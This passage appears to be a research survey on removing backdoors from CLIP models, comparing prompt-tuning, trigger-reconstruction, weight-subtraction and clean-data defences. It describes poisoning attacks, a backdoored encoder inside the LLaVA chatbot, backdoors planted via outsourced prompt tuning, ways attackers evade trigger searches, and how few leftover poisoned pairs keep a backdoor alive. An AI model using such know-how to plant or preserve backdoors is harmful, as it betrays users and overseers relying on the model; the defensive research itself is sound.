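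Training the prompts on labels alone doesn't work. The ASR for BadCLIP was 98.1% after ordinary visual prompt tuning, with an accuracy of 64.3%. RVPT therefore adds a second loss that pushes the model's internal vectors away from those of the poisoned model. Let $c_i^d$ be the summary vector of image $i$ at layer $d$ with the prompts in place, and $\sigma_i^d$ the same vector in the original model. With prompts from layer $D$ onwards in an encoder of $L$ layers, the loss for a batch is

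$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RVPT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\alpha}{L-D}\sum_{i}\sum_{d=D+1}^{L}\cos(c_i^d,\sigma_i^d)$$

with $\alpha$ set to 2. The cross-entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ compares each image with captions of the form "a photo of a banana", so the model still classifies by matching images with text.

Like PAR, RVPT pushes the model away from its poisoned state, but it changes only the prompts and uses labels instead of captions. Zhang and colleagues argue that the prompts can keep only the features that help tell the classes apart, because the second loss penalises all others, including the trigger.

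Prompt tuning used 16 ImageNet images per class. The models were again re-poisoned ViT-B/32 encoders with "banana" as the target. For comparison, CleanCLIP used 250,000 CC3M pairs. ISSBA gives every image its own nearly invisible trigger, and TrojVQA needs a trigger in both the image and the text. Each cell gives the ASR and then the accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP | RVPT |
|---|---|---|---|
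| BadNet | 82.7 / 63.0 | 23.8 / 57.9 | 0.1 / 62.8 |
| Blended | 98.5 / 62.6 | 0.3 / 57.7 | 0.0 / 62.4 |
| ISSBA | 60.0 / 61.7 | 15.6 / 59.2 | 0.0 / 61.9 |
| WaNet | 87.2 / 62.4 | 11.1 / 59.1 | 0.0 / 62.5 |
| TrojVQA | 99.8 / 62.8 | 85.6 / 58.2 | 0.1 / 62.6 |
| BadCLIP | 99.8 / 61.3 | 89.7 / 57.6 | 2.8 / 61.8 |

After RVPT, the model also correctly classified 58.9% of images with the BadNet patch and 53.9% of those with the BadCLIP patch, about the same as a clean CLIP model. On ViT-L/14, the highest ASR was 2.1%, and accuracy fell by less than 1.1 points.

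One image per class was enough to bring the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNet and Blended close to zero. BadCLIP needed eight images per class to fall below 5%, and going beyond 16 brought no further gain. A small task needs few images in total. For Oxford Pets, which has 37 cat and dog breeds, 16 per class comes to 592. Training on these for two and a half minutes brought the ASR to between 0.3% and 1.6% for three attacks and raised accuracy from about 84% to 88.6%.

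#### Classes and datasets outside the tuning set

The defence still worked when the tuning images included none from the attacker's target class. With no banana images, BadCLIP's attack success rate was 3.4% and accuracy was 61.9%. On Pets, leaving out the target breed lowered accuracy by about two points, and the attack still failed.

Zhang and colleagues next tuned on ImageNet and tested on other datasets. The attack success rate was between 0.5% and 2.9% on Pets and Caltech101. Accuracy on Caltech101 fell from about 93% to 89.6%, lower than with CleanCLIP. This is a fairly easy test of transfer because the targets, "samoyed" and "accordion", are both ImageNet classes. The experiment also left out BadCLIP, the hardest attack.

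The method did worse on unusual images of familiar classes. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy fell from about 31% to 17%, compared with about 26% for CleanCLIP. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions, it fell from 66% to 58%. The ASR for BadCLIP was 12.8% on ImageNet-A and 6.8% on ImageNet-R. I would expect these accuracy losses because the method discards features that aren't needed for the tuning images. If a user's task images are all studio photographs, the model may perform badly on phone pictures.

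### Tuning a prompt for each class

Kong and colleagues leave both encoders unchanged and tune only the text that represents each class. Their method, class-wise backdoor prompt tuning, puts four trainable vectors next to each class name, so every class has its own prompt. The method uses a gap they had observed between triggered images and genuine images of the target class. A small shift in the class descriptions can move the boundary between classes into that gap.

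To find out where the boundary should go, the method imitates the trigger. For each clean image $x$ it takes the wrong class that the model considers most likely and picks the picture $x^+$ of that class whose vector lies furthest away. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the image that minimises

$$\cos\big(u(x+\delta),u(x)\big)-\cos\big(u(x+\delta),u(x^+)\big)$$

where $u(\cdot)$ is the image encoder's output. The altered image loses its own content and drifts towards the wrong class, much as a triggered image does. The prompts then learn to give clean and altered images their true labels.

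Kong and colleagues also used 16 ImageNet images per class, with seven attacks on a re-poisoned ResNet-50. The average attack success rate fell from 85.2% to 0.4%, and average accuracy stayed at 58.9%. The success rate fell from 98.8% to 0.5% for BadCLIP and from 97.9% to 0.3% for TrojVQA. The method still worked against BadCLIP with one image per class.

The choice of wrong-class picture and the length of the prompt both mattered a good deal. When the method picked the nearest picture of the wrong class instead of the furthest, the attack success rate (ASR) for BadCLIP was 24.7%. Lengthening the prompt from one vector to sixteen lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 55.8%.

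Kong and colleagues tested the prompts on four variants of ImageNet and report that the distribution shift hardly mattered. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs, the ASR rose by only 0.12 points. But all four variants use ImageNet's class names, so every class had a tuned prompt. A user who adds a class later has no tuned prompt for it. Because the encoders have not changed, a triggered image still gets the vector the attacker intended.

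*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) deals with attackers who leave the encoders clean and poison the prompt tuning, so that the tuned prompts carry the backdoor. This is a reason to tune one's own prompts instead of downloading them.

### Which option suits which use

The right choice depends mostly on which part of CLIP the user's system relies on. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) located the backdoors planted by BadEncoder, BadCLIP and the attack of Carlini and Terzis by swapping encoders between clean and poisoned models. For all three attacks, a poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder gave an ASR of at least 99.9% on a ten-class task, while a clean image encoder with a poisoned text encoder gave about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. These backdoors are therefore in the image encoder, and any system that uses the poisoned image encoder also contains them.

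A fixed classifier is the easiest case, and labelled task images can fully replace caption pairs. With 16 images per class, both prompt-tuning methods preserved a strong model's accuracy. Class-wise prompts work on any encoder, while RVPT needs a vision transformer. Fine-tuning the whole encoder makes sense for users who have thousands of images and don't plan to use the model for anything else. Training only a linear classifier is a poor choice unless the encoder is already clean.

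**Open-ended search** is harder because users can type anything, so there is no list of classes to tune for. Zhang and colleagues put one triggered image into a searchable collection and searched with captions of the target class. The image appeared in the top ten results for 74.7% of the captions with the poisoned model, 13.3% after CleanCLIP and none after RVPT. Search accuracy fell from 73.2% to 69.9% with RVPT and to 69.0% with CleanCLIP. Xiang and colleagues found that the same kinds of backdoor had almost no effect on image-text retrieval, so the danger probably depends on whether an attacker can get a triggered image into the collection, which is possible in a shop that accepts pictures from sellers but not in a closed archive.

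There is little evidence from labelled images on retrieval. ImageNet has no natural captions, so Wang and colleagues used 20,000 CC3M pairs instead to test GARD on this task. The ASR was 2.6% or less, but retrieval accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points. Retrieval also uses the text encoder, which labelled images do little to check. Xiang and colleagues built a backdoor that is only in the text encoder and is activated by a trigger word in the query. The share of searches that returned the attacker's target first rose by 52.5 points, while the image encoder remained practically clean. Neither RVPT nor fine-tuning the image encoder changes the weights that hold such a backdoor.

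Class-wise prompts and linear classifiers don't protect an image encoder inside a larger model, because the larger model uses the encoder's output directly. Zhang and colleagues placed a poisoned ViT-L/14 in the chatbot LLaVA-1.5 and had it caption COCO photographs. The target class appeared in 95.1% of the captions for triggered images. CleanCLIP reduced this to 23.0%, ordinary visual prompt tuning to 81.2% and RVPT to 0%.

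However, the captions themselves got worse. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with captions written by people, was 7.7 with a clean encoder, 6.2 with the poisoned one, 4.5 after RVPT and 4.3 after CleanCLIP. LLaVA was trained on the original encoder's vectors, so any cleaning that changes them enough to remove a backdoor also makes them harder for LLaVA to interpret. Retraining the part of LLaVA that connects it to the encoder might recover the loss, but that requires image-text data, which a user with only labelled task images doesn't have.

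## Methods that look for the trigger and need fewer clean examples

Cleaning would be easy if the defender knew the trigger. Someone who downloads a suspect checkpoint usually doesn't, but can use its weights to search for a pattern with the same effect. Four recent methods build on this idea by estimating the trigger, the target label or both, and aiming the cleaning at that behaviour. A good estimate can greatly reduce the clean data needed, but a bad one may leave the backdoor in place.

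The search is harder on CLIP than on an ordinary classifier, which has a fixed list of labels that a defender can test one by one. CLIP accepts any caption, so the attacker's target could be any phrase. These methods mostly search a list of classes, often the 1,000 in ImageNet, and rely on the target being one of them or close to one.

### The three stages of InverTune

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, begin by finding the target label. They search for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible when added to all of them. On a clean model the class that gains most varies from run to run. On a backdoored model, poisoning has made one wrong answer much easier to reach than the others, so the perturbation tends to push images towards the attacker's target.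 The method picks the class $y$ whose share of the predictions rises most:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\big(P_{\text{perturbed}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

A model with a BadCLIP backdoor targeting "mushroom" labelled 6 of 50,000 clean images as mushrooms, but 48,623 of the perturbed ones. Other attacks gave a weaker signal. With WaNet, the share of images labelled "mushroom" rose by 26.4 percentage points, and the share labelled "agaric", a kind of mushroom, rose by 26.0. With BadEncoder, the target's share rose by only 4.2 points, though the next largest rise was 0.6 points.

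The second stage reconstructs a trigger for that label. It consists of a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, so a triggered image is $\tilde{x}=m\odot p+(1-m)\odot x$. The search minimises

$$5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+0.5\,\|u(\tilde{x})-u(x)\|+\big(1-\text{SSIM}(\tilde{x},x)\big)+0.01\,\|m\|_1$$

where $u(\cdot)$ is the image encoder's output. The first term pulls the triggered image towards the target caption and away from the other class captions. The second stops the image's vector from moving further than necessary, the third keeps the picture looking similar (SSIM measures visual similarity), and the last keeps the mask small. The result need not look like the real trigger. For Blended and WaNet it was an irregular pattern, but it still worked on 90.2% and 90.8% of images, against about 96% for the real triggers.

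In the third stage, the method compares the model's internal activations on clean images and on the same images with the reconstructed trigger. It selects the layers that differ unusually strongly, sorts their neurons into two clusters, and tunes only the cluster with the larger differences. In a ResNet-50 only the last of the four main blocks qualified. Let $C$ be the selected neurons, $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$, $s(x,y)$ the similarity between an image and its class caption, and $s^P$ the same similarity in the poisoned model. The loss is

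$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}}=\sum_{i\in C}\big(a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde{x})\big)^2+\beta\,\big(s(x,y)-s^P(x,y)\big)^2$$

The first term trains the neurons to respond to a triggered image as they do to the clean one, and the second preserves the ordinary matches between images and captions. With $\beta=0$, accuracy fell to 0.1%. With the default of 0.5, accuracy was 55.3% and the ASR was 0.5% against BadCLIP. With $\beta=1$, the ASR was 5.9%.

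#### Results against CleanCLIP and PAR

The main tests used OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, re-poisoned with 500,000 CC3M pairs at a rate of 0.3%. CleanCLIP and PAR each used 500,000 clean CC3M pairs, and InverTune used 50,000 images from ImageNet's training set. Each cell gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 87.7 / 58.2 | 4.6 / 51.9 | 6.0 / 53.6 | 0.0 / 56.1 |
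| Blended | 96.4 / 58.7 | 52.4 / 51.4 | 0.2 / 54.2 | 0.1 / 53.5 |
| SIG | 82.6 / 58.3 | 36.7 / 51.4 | 22.9 / 52.0 | 0.3 / 54.3 |
| WaNet | 96.2 / 58.6 | 25.0 / 51.5 | 4.5 / 53.9 | 0.1 / 54.8 |
| BadEncoder | 80.1 / 53.1 | 5.2 / 55.3 | 2.3 / 54.3 | 1.0 / 55.8 |
| BadCLIP | 98.4 / 58.3 | 75.2 / 54.2 | 17.8 / 51.0 | 0.5 / 55.3 |

InverTune had the lowest ASR in every row and the highest accuracy in all but one. The figures for the other two methods depend heavily on tuning. CleanCLIP's earlier results against BadCLIP varied by 50 points, and Sun and colleagues had to change PAR's learning rates because the original ones did not reproduce its published performance on the larger clean set. Even so, none of the earlier ASRs for CleanCLIP or PAR against BadCLIP comes near 0.5%.

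*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) reports consistent results from an outside test, which compares CASCADE, a method for detecting poisoned training pairs, with InverTune and other methods. Over nine attacks, InverTune lowered the average ASR from 80.4% to 0.5% and accuracy from 58.9% to 55.9%.

Against BadCLIP, InverTune reduced accuracy roughly twice as much on vision transformers as on the ResNet-50. It brought the ASR below 0.2% on both ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, but accuracy fell from 66.8% to 59.8% on ViT-B/16 and from 61.0% to 54.8% on ViT-B/32.

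On an unpoisoned public model, InverTune lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 points, from 59.7% to 59.1% or 59.0%, depending on which class the search picked. PAR had lowered it by about five points.

#### Whether a small amount of arbitrary clean data is enough

Sun and colleagues' method used 50,000 images, although they describe it as needing only a small amount of arbitrary clean data. Their description is true of the last stage, which tunes the model for 200 steps on a single batch of 64 images. Finding the target and the trigger also requires images to search with.

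The reported figure of a tenth of the clean data comes from comparing 50,000 images with 500,000 pairs for the other methods. Those methods more often use 100,000 or 250,000 pairs, which makes the figure a half or a fifth. The larger saving is in labeling, because the images need only a class name instead of a caption.

The experiments support less well the claim that the clean images can be "arbitrary". All of them came from ImageNet, which also supplied the accuracy test and contains the target classes. Sun and colleagues varied the attack, the target, the architecture and the poisoning rate, but not the number of clean images or their source. The model kept its ability to match COCO photographs with captions, with an average top-ten score of 71.0% before cleaning and 69.5% after, so the cleaning did not merely fit the model to ImageNet. There is still no published result for cleaning with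 a set such as 2,000 product photographs.

### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* takes a different route with a method it calls TBAR, which first strengthens the backdoor. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights of the poisoned model. The defender fine-tunes it on a small set that contains only triggered images with captions naming the target, which gives new weights $\theta_{b+t}$. The difference between the two is a direction in weight space that makes the backdoor stronger, so moving the original model the opposite way should weaken it:

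$$\hat{\tau}=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat{\theta}=\theta_b-\alpha\,\hat{\tau}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. The method works only if the direction affects triggered images but has little effect on clean ones, a property called weight disentanglement. Measurements on CLIP image encoders support this for the BadNet, Blended and WaNet triggers.

Finding the direction requires no clean data. With the real trigger, 1,500 triggered pairs were enough, and larger sets gave no clear improvement. On ViT-L/14, where CleanCLIP had left most of the BadCLIP backdoor in place, the ASR fell from 100.0% to 0.1% and accuracy from 74.8% to 72.7%. In separate tests on single-task classifiers, mixing clean examples into the triggered set made the trade-off between accuracy and ASR worse.

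The method still needs clean images to choose $\alpha$. The CLIP experiments used 5,000 labelled ImageNet training images, spread evenly over the classes, to measure the model's performance at each strength. The model is not trained on these images, and a 10% error in $\alpha$ made little difference in the single-task tests. A user could probably use labelled images from their own task instead, but that would not check accuracy on other tasks.

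#### When the trigger is unknown

Most users don't have 1,500 images with the attacker's trigger. For these users, the same work combines TBAR with DECREE, a method for detecting poisoned encoders. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to clean images, makes the encoder give them all nearly the same vector. The defender then stamps this pattern on images, notes which ImageNet class the model predicts, and uses that class name to build image-text pairs that substitute for the real triggered ones.

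The real backdoor kept weakening after the substitute trigger had stopped working, so the search raises $\alpha$ for about ten more steps. It stops earlier if accuracy falls below 90% of its starting value for ViT-B/32 or 98% for ViT-L/14. The table compares the true and estimated triggers, with ASR followed by accuracy in each cell. The poisoned models had an accuracy of about 61.5% for ViT-B/32 and 74.8% for ViT-L/14.

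| Trigger | ViT-B/32, true | ViT-B/32, estimated | ViT-L/14, true | ViT-L/14, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.4 / 59.3 | 0.3 / 60.3 | 0.1 / 74.2 | 15.3 / 74.3 |
| Blended | 0.1 / 60.5 | 0.9 / 55.6 | 0.2 / 74.3 | 1.2 / 73.7 |
| WaNet | 0.1 / 60.1 | 0.6 / 56.9 | 0.2 / 74.1 | 0.0 / 74.4 |

For most of these backdoors, the estimate worked nearly as well as the real trigger, though it lowered accuracy by several more points against Blended and WaNet on the smaller model. On the larger model, it left 15.3% of the BadNet backdoor. There is no result for BadCLIP, the attack that clean fine-tuning handles worst, because DECREE fails to detect it and the method therefore has nothing to subtract.

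A trigger direction learned from one model can also work on another. A direction learned from an ImageNet classifier cut the ASR of a SUN397 classifier with the same BadNet patch from 91.2% to 1.0%, even though the patch triggered a different label there. Transfer worked less well with Blended, where accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.9%. Both classifiers came from the same CLIP model, so this would help mainly when one attacker has reused a trigger across several versions of one checkpoint.

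### Repairing poisoned prompts

A company without the staff to adapt CLIP may send its data to an outside provider, who tunes prompts and returns a finished classifier. The provider can plant a backdoor in the small network that generates the prompts. *CLIP-Inspector* covers this case, which scanning the encoders would miss.

For each candidate class $c$, it searches for a faint change $\delta$ that makes unrelated images look like that class to the model. With $l_k$ the model's similarity score for class $k$, it minimises

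$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}l_k(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255$$

The set $D$ holds 1,000 unlabelled photographs that show none of the candidate classes. A class stands out if the search reaches a low loss quickly and the resulting change works on most held-out images. The test was correct on 47 of 50 models, and scanning 50 classes took less than an hour on one A100 GPU.

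The repair adds the reconstructed trigger to a small set of labelled task images, keeps their correct labels, and tunes the prompts again for a few steps. *CLIP-Inspector* also reports three controls that received the same kind of tuning without the right trigger. The table gives the ASR (%) averaged over ten datasets. "BadCLIP" here is an attack that tunes a nearly invisible overlay together with the prompts, not the patch attack of the same name discussed so far. SIBA changes only about 3% of an image's pixels.

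| Attack | Before repair | Clean images only | Random noise | Trigger for a wrong class | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (prompt version) | 99.0 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 60.3 | 7.6 |
| Blended | 99.7 | 87.3 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 7.6 |
| SIBA | 66.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| WaNet | 92.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 | 70.0 | 5.3 |

This is the most direct evidence that information about the trigger can replace clean data. Tuning on clean images alone removed little of three of the four backdoors, while tuning with the right trigger removed nearly all of each. Any tuning removed most of the fourth backdoor, SIBA. Average accuracy stayed within a point of its starting value in every condition.

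*CLIP-Inspector* also varied the images used in the search, which Sun and colleagues did not. For the prompt version of BadCLIP, the reconstructed trigger worked on 95.3% of images when the search used 1,000 photographs, 89.2% with 500 and 60% with 100. Using images from the task itself raised the 95.3% only to 98.6%. About a thousand images were therefore enough, and their source made little difference. InverTune could plausibly also work with far fewer than 50,000, but its search covers 1,000 classes and its triggers include visible patches, so these numbers may not carry over.

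### A clean set chosen around the trigger

Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, keep CleanCLIP's fine-tuning but choose the clean pairs differently. Their method, EftCLIP, checks the suspect model against FastSAM, a model the defender trusts, which outlines objects in a picture when given their names.

The poisoned model first lists the objects it recognises in an image, and FastSAM then looks for each of them. If the list for a photograph of a boat starts with "umbrella" and FastSAM finds no umbrella, "umbrella" is probably the attacker's target label. The method also crops the regions that FastSAM outlines and runs them through the poisoned model again to find which true labels occur together with the trigger. The clean set then includes a larger share of captions with those labels.

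The resulting set contains 100,000 pairs for small CC3M models and 250,000 for the OpenAI model, as many as CleanCLIP uses, although Hossain and colleagues call it compact. EftCLIP removed slightly more of the BadNet backdoor than CleanCLIP did. On the re-poisoned OpenAI model, it left an ASR of 13.9% with an accuracy of 58.2%, against 17.0% and 57.0% for CleanCLIP. On the CC3M model, the ASR was 9.7% against 10.6%. These were single runs, so differences of one to three points could easily be chance. Against WaNet, EftCLIP left an ASR of 12.3%, while Bansal and colleagues had reached 0.1% on a similar model with ordinary CleanCLIP.

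The search also needs images that already contain the trigger. Hossain and colleagues stamped the trigger on 500 or 1,000 images, and the method flagged 87% to 90% of them. A user who has only the checkpoint and clean photographs would have no triggered images for the search to find. EftCLIP suits someone who still has the suspect training data, and that person could also try to filter the data directly.

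### What each method needs

All of these methods need the model's weights, so none works on a model available only through an online service. The table lists how much clean data the published experiments used.

| Method | Clean pairs | Labelled images | Triggered examples | Trusted second model | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP and PAR, for comparison | 100,000 to 500,000 | None | None | None | Yes |
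| InverTune | None | 50,000, of which 64 for the final tuning | None | None | Yes |
| TBAR, trigger known | None | 5,000 to set the strength | 1,500 pairs | None | Yes |
| TBAR with DECREE | None, but clean images for the trigger search | 5,000 to set the strength | None | A clean CLIP model if the trigger gives a weak signal | Yes |
| CLIP-Inspector | None, but 1,000 unlabelled images for the trigger search | A small set from the user's task | None | None | Yes, including the tuned prompts |
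| EftCLIP | 100,000 or 250,000 | None | 500 or 1,000 images in the tests | A segmentation model | Yes |

A user who has a suspect image encoder and doesn't know the trigger is left with either InverTune or TBAR with DECREE. InverTune has the stronger results, especially against the BadCLIP patch. Prompt-tuning defences that skip trigger reconstruction need even fewer images, about 16 per class, but the prompts they produce work for only one list of classes, whereas InverTune and TBAR return a repaired encoder.

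### When the estimate is wrong

Sun and colleagues deliberately gave InverTune the wrong target for a BadCLIP model whose real target was "mushroom". After cleaning, the ASR was 1.0% with "agaric" (a closely related class), 49.4% with "maillot" (the third-ranked class in the search) and 78.9% with "bee" (chosen at random). Accuracy was 55.3% with the right target and 56.5% with "bee", so a user who checked only accuracy would have thought the failed repair was slightly better.

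Even when the target is known, the defense still needs a good trigger. When Sun and colleagues replaced the reconstructed trigger with ordinary adversarial changes aimed at the target, "mushroom", the attack success rate after tuning was 33.4%, compared with 0.5% for the full method.

The search can also pick the wrong target. Wang and colleagues ran InverTune against BadVision, the optimised overlay from their own tests. The target was again "mushroom", but the search picked "maraca" because its share of predictions rose by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for "mushroom". After cleaning, the ASR was still 55.7%. A modified BadCLIP attack also misled the search, but InverTune removed most of that backdoor once the researchers supplied the correct target.

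Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between InverTune's small adversarial patch and triggers that cover the whole image. That can't be the full explanation, because Sun and colleagues identified the target correctly for Blended, SIG and WaNet, whose triggers also cover the whole image. An overlay that the attacker has optimised may be harder to find than a fixed one.

The size of the rise does little to show a user whether the answer is wrong. The correct answer for BadEncoder rose by 4.2 points, less than the wrong answer for BadVision. Repeating the search might help, because the winning class varies between runs on a clean model, but a stable answer can also be a quirk of the original model. In TBAR's test with DECREE's pattern, a model carrying a SIG backdoor kept predicting "television", and so did the clean CLIP model. The researchers found that "banana" had gained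 most only when they compared the two models' scores. A user with a trusted copy of the same model could make this comparison too, but would often have no need to repair the suspect one.

Attackers who know the defence can make the search harder, but doing so can weaken the attack. *CLIP-Inspector* trained a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, and the attack's success rate fell to 64%. Against another attack, built to resist reconstruction, the trigger that InverTune reconstructed worked on only 63.5% of images, yet tuning with it still brought the ASR to almost zero. A model can also carry several backdoors. When one model had four targets, one round of InverTune left three of them with an ASR above 20%, and a second round lowered all four to 2.3% or less.

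*CLIP-Inspector* reports no results for semantic triggers, where an ordinary object or scene activates the backdoor. InverTune assumes that the poison is in the image encoder, so it does not search for backdoors in the text encoder, like the one Xiang and colleagues built.

The other gap in the evidence is backdoors planted through poisoned web data. InverTune could not identify the target at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, but that backdoor had an ASR of only 1.3%, so there was little to detect. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model from scratch, a quarter of that poisoning rate gave an ASR of 95%. Sun and colleagues tested InverTune only on models poisoned by fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that its target search can find a backdoor this strong when so little of the training data is poisoned.

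## Experiments that leave poisoned pairs in the clean set

Every cleaning method described so far assumes that the clean set contains no poison. Bansal and colleagues assumed this about their copy of CC3M, and most later studies do the same. Two groups tested what happens when the assumption is false by deliberately adding a few poisoned pairs to the clean set. In one test, five poisoned pairs among 100,000 kept a backdoor working on 30% to 50% of triggered images. In the other, a different cleaning method removed most of a backdoor despite 50 poisoned images among 250,000.

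### Five or ten poisoned pairs among 100,000

Verma and colleagues used the ResNet-50 models they had pretrained on 3 million and 6 million pairs, 0.05% of which carried the noise patch. They cleaned these models with CleanCLIP for 20 epochs on 100,000 pairs, 5 or 10 of which were poisoned. A defender would have roughly that many poisoned pairs left after drawing 100,000 pairs from the pretraining data and filtering out 80% to 90% of the poison.

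The table compares the best results with a pure set and with five poisoned pairs. Accuracy losses are relative to the poisoned model.

| Pretraining | Pure clean set | Five poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only, 3 or 6 million pairs | ASR of 5% or less, no accuracy lost | ASR of 30% to 50%, no accuracy lost |
| With self-matching loss, 6 million pairs | ASR of 5% or less, 45% of accuracy lost | ASR of 5% or less, about 80% of accuracy lost |
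| With self-matching loss, 3 million pairs | ASR of 5% or less, 17% of accuracy lost | ASR never below 90% |

Verma and colleagues see the first row as a reason to pretrain with the contrastive loss alone, because these models can still be partly cleaned with an imperfect set. But an ASR of 30% to 50% is far above their limit of 5%, and an attacker could try a second or third image. The models pretrained with the added self-matching loss, which makes a backdoor harder to remove even with pure data, did much worse. The 6-million-pair model started at about 24% accuracy, so losing 80% of that leaves it at about 5%.

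The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. For the 3-million-pair models, Verma and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.004 with the pure set, but none above 0.00003 with the impure sets. The learning rate strongly affects how much of a backdoor CleanCLIP removes, so these runs may have failed partly because their learning rates were too low.

The 6-million-pair results are less affected by this problem. The impure runs used learning rates up to at least 0.0007, while the highest rate tried with a pure set on the model pretrained with the contrastive loss alone was 0.00003. That model's ASR of 30% to 50% is therefore the most reliable figure in the experiment. It is also a best case, like Verma and colleagues' results with pure sets.

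### Fifty poisoned images among 250,000

Singh and colleagues ran a similar test with PAR on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, which they had poisoned by fine-tuning with the striped overlay. They added 50 images with the same overlay to their 250,000 clean pairs. The poisoned share was 0.02%, four times the share in the five-pair test.

They also fine-tuned the same kind of model with RoCLIP. Because that method is meant for poisoned data, they used a set of 400,000 pairs, including 2,000 poisoned ones, that was as heavily poisoned as the set that had planted the backdoor. The table shows the results of both methods on the striped overlay, in per cent.

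| Fine-tuning | Poisoned share | ImageNet accuracy | ASR | Retrieval ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | | 57.6 | 95.6 | 98.2 |
| PAR | 0 | 53.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| PAR | 0.02 | 50.8 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| RoCLIP | 0.5 | 47.9 | 7.0 | 4.9 |

Singh and colleagues describe PAR's cleaning with the 50 images as effective. It removed most of the backdoor, but cleaning with the pure set removed practically all of it and kept 2.7 points more accuracy. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, because accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points and the ASR by 0.1 across three repeated runs with the pure set. A 2.7-point loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is odd for only 50 images, and the run may have differed in some other way.

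RoCLIP weakened a backdoor while training on a set full of poisoned pairs, but the model lost almost 10 points of accuracy. It was much less effective against patches, leaving an ASR of 75.1% for the noise patch and 82.0% for the striped patch.

### What a leftover pair does during cleaning

When the clean set contains no poisoned pairs, the backdoor never contributes to the loss. If a poisoned pair is left in, training rewards the model once per epoch for matching a triggered image with a banana caption, which works against removing the backdoor.

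The contrastive loss also makes the push stronger as cleaning succeeds. For a poisoned image $i$, let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the image's own caption among all the captions in the batch:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\langle u_i,v_i\rangle/t}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle u_i,v_k\rangle/t}},\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log q_i)}{\partial\langle u_i,v_i\rangle}=-\frac{1-q_i}{t}$$

The derivative gives how strongly training pulls the image and its caption together. While the backdoor is intact, the triggered image already matches the banana caption, so $q_i$ is close to 1 and the pull is close to zero. As cleaning breaks the link, $q_i$ falls and the pull grows. A leftover pair therefore has little effect at first and counteracts cleaning most once the backdoor has started to fade. This may be why cleaning stalled at an ASR of 30% to 50% in the contrastive-only models, although neither group measured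 the effect directly.

Five poisoned pairs over 20 epochs expose the model to the backdoor only 100 times, spread over about 15,600 updates. Pretraining had exposed Verma and colleagues' 3-million-pair model to it about 96,000 times (1,500 pairs over 64 epochs).

Keeping an old backdoor alive seems to take much less poison than planting a new one by fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues poisoned an OpenAI model with the striped patch and got an ASR of 92% with 0.05% poisoned data (200 pairs). Sun and colleagues got only 1.3% with 0.01%. The five leftover pairs made up 0.005% of the clean set. The comparison is rough because the models and triggers differ, but it makes sense that a model needs fewer examples to retain a link than to learn it.

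If the clean set has as high a share of poisoned pairs as typical poisoned training data, it could even plant a backdoor in a model that had none. PAR can remove a backdoor a second time, but the model loses accuracy again. Singh and colleagues poisoned a model, cleaned it, poisoned it again and cleaned it again. The ASR dropped to 0.1% both times, while accuracy fell from 58.6% to 53.5% after the first cleaning and to 48.2% after the second.

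### Why the two tests can disagree

PAR's model saw far more poison during cleaning than CleanCLIP's. Fifty images over ten epochs come to 500 reminders in about 1,220 updates, and roughly a third of the batches contained at least one. Yet PAR removed more of its backdoor. Neither the number of reminders nor the poisoned share can explain this, but the two experiments differ in at least four other ways:

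- **Trigger.** Verma and colleagues used a noise patch, and Singh and colleagues used an overlay, which is usually easier to remove.
- **Model.** One group cleaned small models with 16% to 24% accuracy, and the other a strong public model with 57.6%.
- **Loss.** Only PAR's loss pushes the model away again whenever it drifts back towards its poisoned state.
- **Poisoning route.** The small models learned their backdoor over 64 epochs of pretraining, and the public model learned its backdoor in five epochs of fine-tuning.

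The PAR clean set had a poisoning rate 25 times lower than the 0.5% rate in the fine-tuning data that planted its backdoor. The CleanCLIP sets had rates only five or ten times lower than the pretraining data that planted theirs. If this ratio matters more than the absolute figure, the PAR test was the easier one.

A fair comparison of CleanCLIP and PAR would use the same poisoned checkpoint, trigger and leftover poisoned pairs for both. Both methods must be able to remove the backdoor when the clean set is pure, or the effect of the leftover pairs would be hard to see. The noise patch on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 would be suitable. Singh and colleagues cleaned that model with 250,000 pure pairs, and the ASR fell from 89.9% to 6.4% with CleanCLIP and to 0.1% with PAR, at nearly equal accuracy.

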